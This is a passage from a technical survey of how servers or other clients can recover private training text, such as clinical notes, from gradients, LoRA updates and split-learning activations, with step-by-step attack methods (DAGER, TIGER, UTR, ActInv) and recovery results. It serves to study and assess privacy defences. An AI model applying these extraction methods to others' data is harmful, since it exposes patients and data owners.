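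Two results suggest that it would still work. With a single adapter in BERT-Base, ProjRes scored 1.0 at all 12 layers on CoLA and at 11 of them on Yelp. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between different texts' vectors in Llama-3.1-8B grows with depth. However, rounding errors also build up over the layers, and *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) describes the span test as brittle under numerical noise, such as that from low-precision gradients. A server that uses different hardware or number formats from the client's may need a higher threshold.

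### What LoRA exposes

A hospital would not use the LoRA module in these experiments. Its 2,560 neurons give it a rank of 2,560, and its two matrices together have as many entries as the full 5,120 × 5,120 query matrix, so it saves no communication. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives 1 to 64 as the typical range of ranks, and Fed-MedLoRA uses 16.

In the term $BAx$ that LoRA adds to a layer's output, $A$ compresses the token vector to $r$ entries, where $r$ is the rank, and $B$ expands the result again. If $\delta_i$ is the error signal at the layer's output, the chain rule gives

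$$\nabla_A \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left(B^{\top}\delta_i\right) x_i^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_B \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \delta_i \left(A x_i\right)^{\top}$$

Many implementations multiply $BA$ by a constant, which does not change the spans. The gradient of $A$ has $r$ rows, each a weighted sum of full token vectors, while the gradient of $B$ contains only the compressed vectors $Ax_i$.

At the start of training, $B$ normally contains only zeros, so that the module does not change the model's output. Every $B^{\top}\delta_i$ is then zero, and so is the gradient of $A$. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this and shows that the initial gradient of $B$ is the full matrix's gradient multiplied by $A^{\top}$. In the first round of FedSGD, the server therefore receives only compressed token vectors. After the first step, $B$ is no longer zero, and the gradient of $A$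 begins to expose full token vectors. Some variants expose them from the beginning, such as PiSSA, which starts both matrices from the main components of the pretrained weights (*Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, 2026).

With a small rank, the plain span test fails for both matrices, in opposite ways. $A$ has $r$ output neurons, so the exact test can handle at most $r$ tokens. At rank 16, the gradient of $A$ for an 800-token note has only 16 rows. As in the one-neuron example, that is too few to span the note's vectors, so they leave large residuals.

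For $B$, the compressed vectors have only $r$ entries, and a batch with many more than $r$ tokens will usually span all $r$ dimensions. Every candidate then leaves a residual of zero. Jiang and Shen prove this for any layer behind a fixed compression matrix, provided that the gradient has rank $r$, and build a defence on it. They stress that their theorem covers only the ProjRes score, not other membership attacks.

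The available experiments are consistent with this analysis. Sami and colleagues found that DAGER's performance fell sharply when the rank was below the length of their test sequences, which was 16 tokens. *DAGER* reports about 95 per cent word overlap for LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, but that test used rank 256, batches of four short reviews, and three epochs of prior training to move $B$ away from zero.

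### Why a small rank is not a guarantee

A gradient can still contain information about membership when the span test fails. Suppose that the token vectors of an 800-token note are perpendicular to each other and equally long, and that the client trains on this note alone. At rank 16, the rows of $A$'s gradient capture on average 16/800, or 2 per cent, of the squared length of each of the note's vectors. For an unrelated random vector of width 4,096, the average share is 16/4,096, or 0.4 per cent. Both vectors fail a threshold of 0.01 by a wide margin, but a server could still tell them apart by comparing the captured shares. Real token vectors are not perpendicular, so the contrast would probably be weaker. Deng and colleagues report the size of only one LoRA module, which has 2,560 neurons, so their results do not show whether this comparison would work at rank 16.

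The server can also combine gradients from the query, key and value projections in a layer, because all three receive the same token vectors. If the client trains LoRA on all three at rank 16, the server can get up to 48 useful rows instead of 16.

The reversed test is more powerful when a batch contains a single text. The server checks whether the gradient's rows lie in the span of all the candidate's token vectors, rather than whether the candidate's vector lies in the span of the rows. Kalikman and colleagues use this reversed check in a reconstruction attack on encoders. For membership inference, the candidate must have fewer tokens than the width, but the rank need not be large.

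In the one-neuron example, the server sees only the row (2, −1, −1). If the candidate text has the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the row equals twice the first minus the second, so the text passes. If its vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), no weighted sum can produce the −1 in the middle, so the text fails. An 800-token note easily satisfies the condition in a model of width 4,096. But when the batch contains several notes, the rows also contain the other notes' vectors, so the exact check fails unless the server has those notes too.

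A classification head can reveal even more. Clients often train one alongside LoRA, and it usually receives a single full-width vector for each text. If the batch contains one text, every row of the head's gradient is a multiple of that vector. The server can then test whether a candidate is that text, whatever the rank of the LoRA matrices.

*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) is more favourable to small ranks. It treats the random matrix $A$ as a source of noise in training and shows that a smaller rank means more noise. It reports that LoRA resists membership inference on the fine-tuning data, and it uses the noise from $A$ to derive differential privacy, a limit on how much one record can affect what an observer sees, for LoRA with $A$ frozen. But in federated fine-tuning, the server normally knows $A$, because it distributes the matrix or can compute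 it from a shared random seed. The guarantee does not hold against such a server, because a known $A$ only compresses the data and adds no noise.

In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) reconstructed training images from the LoRA gradients of vision transformers. They found that low-rank updates weaken the signal available to the server but do not prevent leakage on their own.

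## Rebuilding sentences from gradients

A server that can test whether a token vector went into a gradient can also rebuild text it has never seen. It tests every token in the vocabulary, keeps those that pass, and tests combinations of them. How long this takes depends mainly on whether the server can check an unfinished sentence, which is possible in decoders but not in encoders.

### Extending a sentence word by word

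*DAGER* (2024) describes the first attack to rebuild whole batches of text exactly from a transformer's gradients. The attack applies the span test to the gradients of the query matrices in the first two layers.

Suppose a client trains GPT-2 on "Ready for discharge on Friday" and "Purulent discharge from the wound", and each word is one token. The vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token and its position, so the server can compute it for every token in the vocabulary at every position. "Ready" and "Purulent" pass the test at position 1, "for" and "discharge" at position 2, and so on. This gives the server ten words and their positions, but not which words came from the same sentence. With two options at each of five positions, there are 32 possible sentences.

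The server uses the second layer's gradient to find which words belong together. The vectors that enter this layer contain context, but the causal mask limits the vector at position 2 to the first two tokens. The server computes this vector for "Ready for", "Ready discharge", "Purulent for" and "Purulent discharge", and checks each against the gradient. Only "Ready for" and "Purulent discharge" pass. It then tries the possible third words after each opening and continues until no extension passes. This step depends on the sentence signature. "Ready discharge" fails only because the vector for "discharge" after "Ready" differs from its vector at the same position after "Purulent".

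The saving is small for two short sentences but grows quickly with the number and length of the texts. For 16 texts of 20 tokens each, there can be $16^{20}$, or about $10^{24}$, combinations, but extending the texts one token at a time takes fewer than 5,000 tests. In Llama models, the first test reveals the words but not their positions, because position enters only through the queries and keys. The server must then try every recovered word at every step, which takes longer but is still feasible.

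In one test on GPT-2 with 32 texts, the first layer reduced the candidates for the opening words from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second layer reduced these to the correct 32. With batches of up to eight texts from three datasets, the average ROUGE-1 score was at least 99.3. (ROUGE scores in this literature usually run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1.)

Earlier attacks worked by gradient matching. LAMP, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2022, starts with random vectors in place of the text, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the vectors until that gradient resembles the client's. A separate language model helps put the words in order. On GPT-2, LAMP scored 73 for single sentences from CoLA but only 9 for batches of eight. On legal texts cut to 512 tokens, one per batch, it scored 10, while DAGER recovered every word.

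### Why encoders are harder

In BERT, the second-layer vector for "discharge" depends on the whole sentence. The server cannot compute that vector for the opening "Purulent discharge" without also guessing "from the wound", so it can test only complete sentences and has to search all combinations.

To reduce this search, DAGER works out the length of each text from the end markers, keeps no more candidate words per position than there are texts in the batch, and stops after 10 million sentences. On Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film-review sentences typically 14 to 27 words long, DAGER scored 100 with one text per batch, 98 with two, 67 with four and 37 with eight. A single text is easy to rebuild because only one word fits each position.

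This protection comes from the cost of the search, not from any lack of information in the gradient, so a better method could remove it. Kalikman and colleagues developed one in June 2026. Their attack, TIGER, replaces the pass-or-fail test with a distance that the server can reduce gradually:

1. The server puts a random vector in place of each unknown static embedding, drawn from the typical range of embeddings at that position in public text.
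2. It runs these vectors through the first 15 layers of the model.
3. At each layer, it measures how far the resulting token vectors lie from the span of the client's gradient.
4. It adjusts the starting vectors to reduce the total distance, over 3,000 steps.
5. It replaces each final vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary.

The server repeats this from 500 random starts and keeps the result with the smallest distance. For a decoder, the server recovers one position at a time. For an encoder, it adjusts all positions together, so it never has to check an unfinished sentence.

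Adjusting everything together can lead several reconstructions to settle on the same text while still having a small distance. TIGER therefore adds the reversed span test, which forces the reconstructions to account for the whole batch. Without this test, ROUGE-1 on an encoder fell from 72 to 41, and in three of ten attacks all four reconstructions copied the same text.

Kalikman and colleagues tested the decoder Gemma-3-4B-IT and the encoder EmbeddingGemma-300M on 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The table gives ROUGE-1 for gradients without added noise.

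| Texts in batch | Decoder, DAGER | Decoder, TIGER | Encoder, LAMP | Encoder, TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 9.8 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 15.2 | 87.8 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 16.0 | 80.9 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 18.5 | 71.0 |
| 16 | not tested | not tested | 23.3 | 60.3 |

They did not run DAGER on the encoder. EmbeddingGemma, like Llama, encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so the first layer's gradients don't reveal the order of the tokens. Even two 16-token passages would leave about $10^{35}$ token arrangements to search.

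On longer texts, TIGER recovers words more accurately than word order. For a single passage of 256 tokens, the encoder attack scored 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but only 26.5 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words recovered in the right order, allowing gaps. A server that used this attack on a clinical note might learn most of the drugs and diagnoses but not always which dose belonged to which drug.

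TIGER also works with rounded gradients. When the client's gradients used the 16-bit format BF16, its decoder score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. But *DAGER* reports scores above 99 on Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, so the method's failure may depend on the number format or the threshold for the test.

Kalikman and colleagues assume that the server knows how many texts are in the batch and how long each one is. They also give the server the gradients of every trainable matrix except the embedding table, which is far more than a client sends when it trains a small module.

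### Adapters on a frozen model

If the client freezes the query matrices, the server doesn't receive the gradients that DAGER needs. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* that adapters can provide a substitute. Their attack, UTR, requires one adapter directly after the embedding table and others between the transformer layers.

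The first adapter receives static embeddings. The server tests every vocabulary item against the span of that adapter's gradient to obtain an unordered bag of words. It then builds candidate sentences from these words and discards those that repeat a word immediately, break grammatical rules or make little sense. Finally, it runs each remaining candidate through the frozen layers and tests the resulting vector against the gradient of a later adapter.

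With GPT-2 or Qwen, the server can check sentence openings, as in DAGER. With BERT, it can check only complete sentences, so the attack depends on the language filters to remove nearly all the wrong combinations early.

Chen and colleagues tested BERT-Base, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B on CoLA, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. In batches of one to eight texts, ROUGE-1 was above 99 for every model and dataset. For Qwen it was 100 even with 128 texts. DAGER scored zero on Qwen, as expected, because it did not have the gradients it uses. The scores for LAMP, and those for DAGER on BERT, match the ones that *DAGER* published for full fine-tuning, so they do not show how well these attacks work against adapters.

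The adapters were also large. Their first layer halved the model's width, to 1,792 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Fed-MedLoRA uses LoRA matrices of rank 16. Recovery got worse as Chen and colleagues made the adapters smaller. They exclude LoRA and other kinds of module from their claims. A client with no adapter after the embedding table also avoids the first stage of the attack as they describe it, although a server might get candidate words another way.

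### When a batch has too many tokens

All these attacks inherit the limit of the span test, which stops working once the number of independent token vectors reaches the model's width. The results for *DAGER* on Rotten Tomatoes show how abruptly this happens:

| Model | Width | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 0 |
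| Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

At about 20 words each, 64 texts contain roughly 1,300 words, which is well above the width of GPT-2, close to that of GPT-2 Large and far below that of Llama-2. Larger models therefore expose more text per update, at least when clients train full-width matrices. If a batch is too large, the server can still recover part of it by using only the strongest directions in the gradient, but the gain is limited. With 128 CoLA sentences on GPT-2, this raised the score from 0 to 30.

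Chen and colleagues prove that the first stage of UTR can identify at most as many tokens as an adapter's first layer has neurons. On GPT2-Large, where that layer has 640 neurons, the score fell from 100 with 32 texts to 0 with 64 on both SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. The smaller adapter is a more likely cause of the drop than GPT-2's one-directional attention, which they suggest is responsible. Qwen's attention is also one-directional, and its score did not fall.

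Qwen's perfect score on batches of 128 Rotten Tomatoes texts is harder to explain, since such a batch has about 2,600 words and the adapter has only 1,792 neurons. The batch has fewer different words, which helps in the first stage, but the second-stage vectors also differ with context. Perhaps many tokens received no error signal. Chen and colleagues used only the first two transformer layers, and a classifier on top of them may have read only the last token's vector.

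### Recovering text from the average of other clients

The attacks so far assume that the server sees each client's update separately. Other clients see only the averaged model, in which all participants' tokens count towards the limit. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., November 2026) presents an attack that recovers whole sentences from this averaged model.

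The attacker is an honest-but-curious client, such as one hospital out of five. It knows the shared weights before and after the round. If the server takes one step along the average gradient, the hospital can divide the change in weights by the step size to get that average, $G$. It then removes its own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$:

$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

Here $c$ is the number of clients, and $R$ is the average gradient of the other four hospitals. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because the attacker needs only the average.

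Every client trains the full model, including the embedding table. If the model has separate tables for input and output, the non-zero rows in the input table's gradient show the attacker which tokens appear in the clients' data. In one test, this method found 866 of 921 distinct tokens, with no false positives.

To put the words in order, the attacker uses the output matrix, which turns the final token vector into a score for every possible next token. Let $x$ be a prefix, meaning the opening part of a sentence, and let $h_x$ be the final-layer vector of its last token. The model multiplies $h_x$ by row $w_v$ of the output matrix to get the score for token $v$, and it converts the scores into probabilities $p(v \mid x)$. If the true next token is $y_x$, the gradient of the error $\ell_x$ for that row is

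$$\frac{\partial \ell_x}{\partial w_v} = \bigl(p(v \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[v=y_x]\bigr)\,h_x$$

where the bracket with the 1 equals 1 if $v$ is the true next token and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the model gives "wound" a probability of 0.2 after "Purulent discharge from the". The negative gradient in the row for "wound" is then 0.8 times the vector for that prefix. If "nose" has a probability of 0.1, its row contains −0.1 times the same vector.

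Adding up all the prefixes in the clients' texts gives the lemma at the centre of the attack. If $o_v$ is row $v$ of the averaged gradient and $\alpha_x$ is the weight of prefix $x$ in the average, then

$$-o_v = \sum_{x:\,y_x=v} \alpha_x h_x \;-\; \sum_x \alpha_x\, p(v \mid x)\, h_x$$

The first sum contains the vectors of all prefixes that $v$ followed. The second is a background that includes every prefix. The row for "wound" therefore records the sentence signatures of the prefixes that came before it. For a common word such as "the", many signatures are added together in one row.

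The attacker uses the lemma in a loop:

1. It builds sentences word by word from the list of words. For each possible next word, it compares the vector of the current prefix with that word's row, after removing the directions that all rows share. It also considers how probable the word is according to the model, and keeps the best four options at each step.
2. It computes the gradient that each complete candidate would produce. If the sentence was in the training data, this gradient should appear in $R$ at the same strength for all the sentence's words. The attacker requires at least three words to agree, including one near the end.
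3. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from $R$ and starts again with what remains.

Removing accepted sentences makes the others easier to find. In a test with 128 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, the first pass recovered 51 sentences and seven more passes recovered another 49. All 100 were exact. The attack recovered none without the comparison based on the lemma, and 48 without the model's word probabilities.

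The 128 sentences correspond to 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the width of the model, Pythia-160M. The attack recovered 123 of 128 extracts from Enron emails and 117 of 128 from medical papers. Both results are better than the headline figure from Shrikanth and colleagues, who report recovering up to 80.2 per cent of sentences exactly from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the width. They count every sentence at the maximum length, so the real multiple is lower if some are shorter. Recovery eventually falls to almost nothing as the averages get larger.

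The attack can exceed the usual limit because its second check depends on the number of distinct words, not the total number of tokens. The check relies on a feature of parallel-residual models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which attention and the feed-forward network read the same input. The first feed-forward network therefore receives only static embeddings, so a word produces the same activation there in every sentence. The attacker can compute these activations and solve for each word's total error signal, provided the number of distinct words does not exceed the number of inner neurons in the network, which is usually four times the model's width.

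GPT-2 and Llama run the feed-forward network after attention, so this check does not work on them. A reduced version of the attack on GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences across all tests, 38 of them exact, and found none in batches of 512. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences.

The attack is also less effective on longer text. When gradients were averaged over 32 emails, recovery was complete for extracts of up to 48 tokens but much lower at 96, where only two thirds of the accepted sentences were correct. An 800-token clinical note is far outside this range. The proof also assumes one unmodified gradient per client and no dropout. When the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the averaged gradient, the attack recovered nothing, although Shrikanth and colleagues point out that an attacker might be able to correct for the rescaling. The attack does not apply to schemes such as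 Fed-MedLoRA, which share neither the embedding table nor the output matrix.

Shrikanth and colleagues also ran DAGER and two other server attacks on the averages, and none recovered any sentence exactly, even when the number of tokens was below the width. One of the other two, which they had to implement themselves, comes from *SOMP* (2026). It targets large batches and long texts by selecting a small set of candidate sentences whose gradients together account for the observed gradient.

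DAGER's score of zero below the width is partly due to how sentences are scored. When a model is trained to predict the next token, the last token of a text is only a prediction target, so it never affects the gradient as an input. DAGER therefore misses it, and the sentence counts as a failure even if every other token is correct.

### Dropout, long texts and local training

Wang and Li of the University of Toronto make the strongest case against the threat in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. They argue that much of the success of reconstruction attacks comes from unrealistic tests, and they see no immediate need for a dedicated defence. They found that the code for earlier attacks computed the client's gradient with the model in evaluation mode, which switches dropout off. A real client trains with dropout on, if the model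 has it.

They corrected this and repeated LAMP on BERT-Base. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the share of words recovered fell from 90 to 80 per cent on an example from CoLA, from 74 to 33 per cent on one from SST-2, and from 79 to 65 per cent on a longer question-answering text. At a rate of 0.3, the share was 50 per cent or less on all three. Each result comes from a single example, and even without dropout LAMP put few of the words in the right order.

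An attacker can estimate which entries dropout removed. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, adjust this estimate together with the text, alternating with a search for the best word order. With dropout active and the embedding table frozen, their attack recovered up to 48.5 percentage points more than the best earlier one and remained effective on batches of up to 128.

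Feng and colleagues worked with full gradients from BERT and RoBERTa models, mostly on texts of fewer than 30 words, so they do not show that the method works on a clinical note or a LoRA update. But they show that dropout is not a dependable defence. Llama models do not use dropout by default, although clients often add it to their LoRA modules. DAGER and ProjRes may be more sensitive to dropout than gradient matching, because they need the client's exact token vectors.

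Wang and Li also argue that long texts, large batches and bigger models protect clients. LAMP did worse on long texts, and worse on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights than on BERT-Base. They expect this to apply to every attack that matches gradients. That may be right, but DAGER and TIGER do not match gradients. DAGER recovered a 512-token text completely and handled larger batches on wider models. A large batch protects against it only once the number of tokens approaches the model's width.

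Wang and Li's last objection concerns FedAvg. They modified LAMP to match the total change in a client's weights instead of a gradient, and it then failed on almost everything, even the three-word sentence "julie felt hot", which it had recovered perfectly from the gradient.

However, the client in that test took a single step on a single sentence. With plain gradient descent, the change in weights after one step is the gradient multiplied by the step size. The server can divide by the step size to recover the gradient, though a more complicated optimiser would make this harder. The failure is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the adapted attack than of missing information in the update.

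For longer local training, the server has only the first and last weights and must estimate those in between. *NL-SME* (2025) describes an attack that averages the gradients at two estimated sets of weights and compares the result with the update. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, October 2026) instead averages the gradients at seven points along a smooth path from the first weights to the last. After 250 local steps on the image collection CIFAR-100, its reconstructions scored 23.2 decibels for similarity to the originals, against 20.3 for a single-point version of NL-SME.

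This work does not answer Wang and Li's objection for language models, because nobody has yet shown that the method works on text. Ghosh and Bhattacharya tested only small images, on networks with four trainable layers, and *NL-SME* also reports results only for images. A picture stays recognisable despite small pixel errors, but a small error in a vector can turn one word into another.

*DAGER* reconstructed text from the FedAvg updates of a GPT-2 client trained on 16 Rotten Tomatoes texts in batches of four. ROUGE-1 was 95.4 after 10 passes, or 40 local steps, and 96.0 after 20 passes. Each step adds a gradient built from the token vectors of the same 16 texts. If the embedding table stays fixed, the vectors entering the first layer hardly change between steps, so more passes add little to their span. The deeper vectors do change as the weights change, which would explain why a step size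 five times larger reduced the score to 84.2.

Shrikanth and colleagues report the same recovery in 20 settings that vary in step size and number of local steps. Their mathematics covers only a single gradient at known weights, so one would expect this result only if the local steps barely changed the model.

The amount of distinct text in an update therefore seems to matter more than the number of local steps. A hospital that trains on 1,000 clinical notes before sending an update combines far more tokens than any of these attacks can handle. A clinic that trains full-width matrices of Llama-3.1-8B on four 800-token notes stays below the limit, and 20 passes over the same notes would not bring it any closer to that limit.

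## Recovering text from activations in split fine-tuning

In split fine-tuning, a hospital that trains on 1,000 notes of 800 tokens each sends the server all 800,000 token vectors separately and in order. Because the vectors are not summed as they are in a gradient, the server only needs to turn each one back into a token, and the limit on how many tokens a gradient can reveal does not apply.

In a two-part split that trains next-token prediction, the server receives the text as labels, so it doesn't need to recover it from the vectors. Attacks on the vectors matter for U-shaped splits, where the labels stay with the client, and for classifiers, whose labels are categories such as diagnoses rather than the input text. They also matter for split inference, in which a user sends the cut-layer vectors of a prompt to a server that runs the rest of the model. Several of the strongest results come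 from split inference, where the attacker's task is easier than in training because the weights stay fixed and dropout is off.

The adversary can invert the vectors in two main ways. It can train a decoder that maps vectors to tokens, or it can adjust a guessed input until that input produces the vectors the adversary received.

### Training a decoder

To train a decoder, the adversary runs public text through its own copy of the client's layers and records the vector at each position. It then trains the decoder to predict the tokens from the vectors. The adversary therefore needs public text that is similar enough to the client's and a way to compute vectors for it, usually the published pretrained weights. An early decoder of this kind, Embed Parrot (2024), reconstructed inputs from the vectors at deep layers of ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-7B.

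In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) attacked a closely related pipeline. In decentralised training, each of several machines runs a few consecutive layers, so every machine after the first receives token vectors from the one before it. Dai and colleagues split each of three models into six stages and gave the attacker the third. The attacker ran Wikipedia articles through the pretrained layers and trained a 12-layer decoder on the resulting vectors. The victim fine-tuned its model for five epochs on other texts, including invented personal records. Dai and colleagues chose five epochs to make the attack harder, because long training moves the victim's vectors away from those the decoder was trained on.

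The table gives the share of items that the attacker recovered with every letter and digit correct and in order, ignoring spaces and special characters.

| Model | Email address | Phone number | Social security number | Date of birth | Bitcoin address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55% | 25% | 76% | 100% | 22% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 62% | 42% | 57% | 99% | 4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 42% | 16% | 38% | 95% | 3% |

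The paper's introduction lists the 62 per cent figure for emails under GPT2-XL, but the detailed results list it under Bloom-7B1. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also tried to extract the same data by prompting the finished model, which produced at most 18 per cent of email addresses and almost no phone numbers.

The attack survives fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the vectors little. For the same text, the cosine similarity between pretrained and fine-tuned vectors was close to 1 in the early layers and stayed above 0.5 in the later ones. The decoder does need the victim's architecture, which the attacker can infer from its own stage. When Dai and colleagues used a Mistral-type decoder against LLaMA3-8B, its perplexity on the personal records rose from 13 to about 2,000. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better for the attacker.)

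A much simpler decoder can also recover a lot of text. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (October 2026) tested a linear map from each vector to a static embedding, followed by a search for the nearest token. They split GPT-2 after its sixth layer and gave the attacker the public weights. Their baseline always guesses the most common token in the attacker's calibration text.

| Text | Baseline | Linear decoder |
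|---|---|---|
| Source code | 20.31% | 64.94% |
| Synthetic clinical notes written from templates | 6.25% | 100% |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 2.64% | 63.25% |

The templates probably explain much of the perfect score on clinical notes, which Politis and Pappas say does not measure recovery from real records. The Wikipedia result is a better guide to recovery from ordinary prose, but it is not an upper limit, since the same kind of decoder recovered about 90 per cent on passages of 128 tokens.

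### Matching a guess to the activations

The other method needs no training text. The adversary puts guessed vectors $e$ in place of the unknown static embeddings, runs them through a copy $F$ of the client's layers, and adjusts them until the output is close to the received vectors $h$:

$$\hat e = \arg\min_{e}\; D\bigl(F(e),\, h\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is a distance measure. The adversary then replaces each vector in $\hat e$ with the token whose embedding is nearest. It must know the weights of the client's layers, at least approximately, but it doesn't need to know anything about the subject of the text.

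*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack of this type called ActInv. The attack starts from randomly chosen rows of the embedding table and adjusts all positions together for 2,000 steps, using cosine distance. The researchers tested it on split inference, with the client running the first five transformer blocks, using ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. On iCliniq, a collection of medical consultations that average 112 tokens, ActInv recovered 92 to 99.9 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model.

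On general questions sent to Qwen3-8B, ActInv scored 99.5 (the average of precision and recall), while a trained decoder scored 43. Once trained, the decoder took 13 seconds per prompt, while ActInv took about seven minutes. Fan and colleagues also compared ActInv with SIPIT, the search that recovers one token at a time. Because SIPIT is slow, they cut each prompt to a tenth of its length, or about four tokens on average. Both attacks scored 99.7, and ActInv was six times faster.

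Decoders and matching attacks tend to fail on different words. Dai and colleagues' decoder did badly on Bitcoin addresses and other random strings, which have no counterpart in the Wikipedia articles it was trained on. A matching attack doesn't depend on familiar text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports that such an attack missed mostly common function words, and suggests that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary language. So even if a decoder would garble a hospital's unusual patient identifiers, a matching attack might still recover them.

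An adversary can also combine the methods. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), a companion study to *LLM-Attack Suite*, names BiSR as the closest earlier attack. BiSR guesses the text with a trained decoder, then refines the guess by matching. Politis and Pappas instead use their linear decoder, fitted on only 32 public passages of 32 tokens, to list 32 candidate tokens for each position. Working from left to right, they run the candidates through the client's layers and keep the two partial texts whose vectors match best. With the cut after GPT-2's sixth layer, this recovered 94.20 per cent of the tokens in held-out Wikipedia passages.

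### What the returned gradients add

During training, the gradient at the cut layer gives the adversary a second source of information. At the top of the model, let $h$ be the final token vector, $w_v$ the output matrix's row for token $v$, and $y$ the true next token. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the direction that most reduces the error $\ell$ is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = w_y - \sum_v p(v)\, w_v$$

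where $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to $v$. The gradient therefore points towards the next token and away from the tokens that the model expected. Residual connections can carry part of this signal back down to the cut.

Politis and Pappas let their attacker draw half of the 32 candidates at each position from the vector and the other half from the gradient at the previous position.

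| Measure (GPT-2, cut after layer 6) | Vectors only | Vectors and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens recovered | 94.20% | 97.38% |
| Whole passages recovered exactly | 13.71% | 37.77% |

The small gain in token recovery produces a much larger gain in exact passages, because a passage counts as exact only if all 32 tokens are right. If errors were independent, these token rates would mean exact recovery of 15 and 43 per cent of passages, close to the observed figures. When Politis and Pappas gave the attacker another passage's gradients, token recovery fell to 93.91 per cent, so the gain comes from information in the passage's own gradients. A crude attack that used only the gradients recovered half the tokens.

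This weakens the protection of a U-shaped split. The client keeps the labels but, in the pipeline Liu and colleagues describe, it sends the server the gradient for the server's output, which depends on the labels. If the client's last part is only the public output matrix, that gradient is the one in the formula. The server computed $h$ and can work out every term except $w_y$, so it can find the one token that fits. This gives it the labels, and therefore the text, without inverting any activations. The calculation is much harder if the client also keeps some transformer layers at the end and trains them privately.

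### A token's own word and its context

High recovery rates in split learning are weaker evidence for the sentence signature than they may seem. The server receives a vector for every position, so it can rebuild the whole text even if each vector reveals only its own token. The signature requires a vector to depend on the other words too.

In the toy model with Ann and Bob, the three vectors for "Ann owes Bob" after one bidirectional layer are (1, 0.33), (0, 1.33) and (−1, 0.33). An attacker who looks up the nearest static embedding to each vector separately finds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which correctly give "Ann", "owes" and "Bob". The lookup works because the residual connection keeps a copy of each word's own embedding in its vector, and the noise added by the other words is too small here to change which embedding is nearest.

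Showing that context leaks requires an attacker to recover "owes" from the vector for "Bob" alone. This is possible in this model because that vector differs between "Ann owes Bob" and "Ann paid Bob".

The experiments differ in which leak they test:

| Experiment | What the attacker uses to recover a word | Leak it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Politis and Pappas, linear decoder | The vector at the word's own position | Own token |
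| SIPIT | The vector at the word's own position and the words recovered so far | Own token |
| Dai and colleagues | A sequence of vectors | Both, mixed together |
| Fan and colleagues, ActInv | The vectors at all positions | Both, mixed together |
| Zhao and colleagues, Rep2Text | The vector of the last token only | Context |

Even the linear decoder does not completely isolate what each vector leaks about its own token. In a templated note, the earlier words may almost determine the next one, so the decoder could use context stored in a vector to guess that vector's token. The baseline of guessing the most common token does not account for this. A stricter baseline would be a language model's guess from the preceding words.

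Zhao and colleagues' recovery of about half the words in a 16-token passage remains the best direct evidence that context can be read from a large model's vector. The distinction between recovering a vector's own token and recovering its context matters to a hospital if it can avoid sending some of the vectors. If a classifier needs only the last token's vector and the client runs the model far enough to produce it, own-token recovery gives the server one token, and any further leakage depends on how much context the server can extract. In a standard split, the server needs the vectors at every position to run its attention layers, so own-token recovery is enough to expose the note.

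### Whether a deeper cut protects

The more layers the hospital runs before the cut, the more each vector mixes with its context and the less it resembles its static embedding. Ramesh, Murugaiyan and Dass published the most favourable evidence for this defence in *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (August 2026). For each possible cut in three sizes of GPT-2, they trained a small neural network to identify the token at a position from that position's vector, which is also an own-token test. They scored privacy as 100 minus the percentage of tokens recovered.

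When the cut was in the first 40 per cent of the layers, the score was near 0, meaning the network recovered almost everything. The score rose sharply for cuts after about 80 per cent of the layers and reached 100 at the deepest cuts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose through the early layers, levelled off, and reached 100 at the deepest cut. Ramesh and colleagues explain the trend with the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. They argue that each layer can only reduce the information that the vectors hold about the text.

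The theorem is correct, but it allows the information to stay the same. For a text $X$ and the vectors $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the mutual information is

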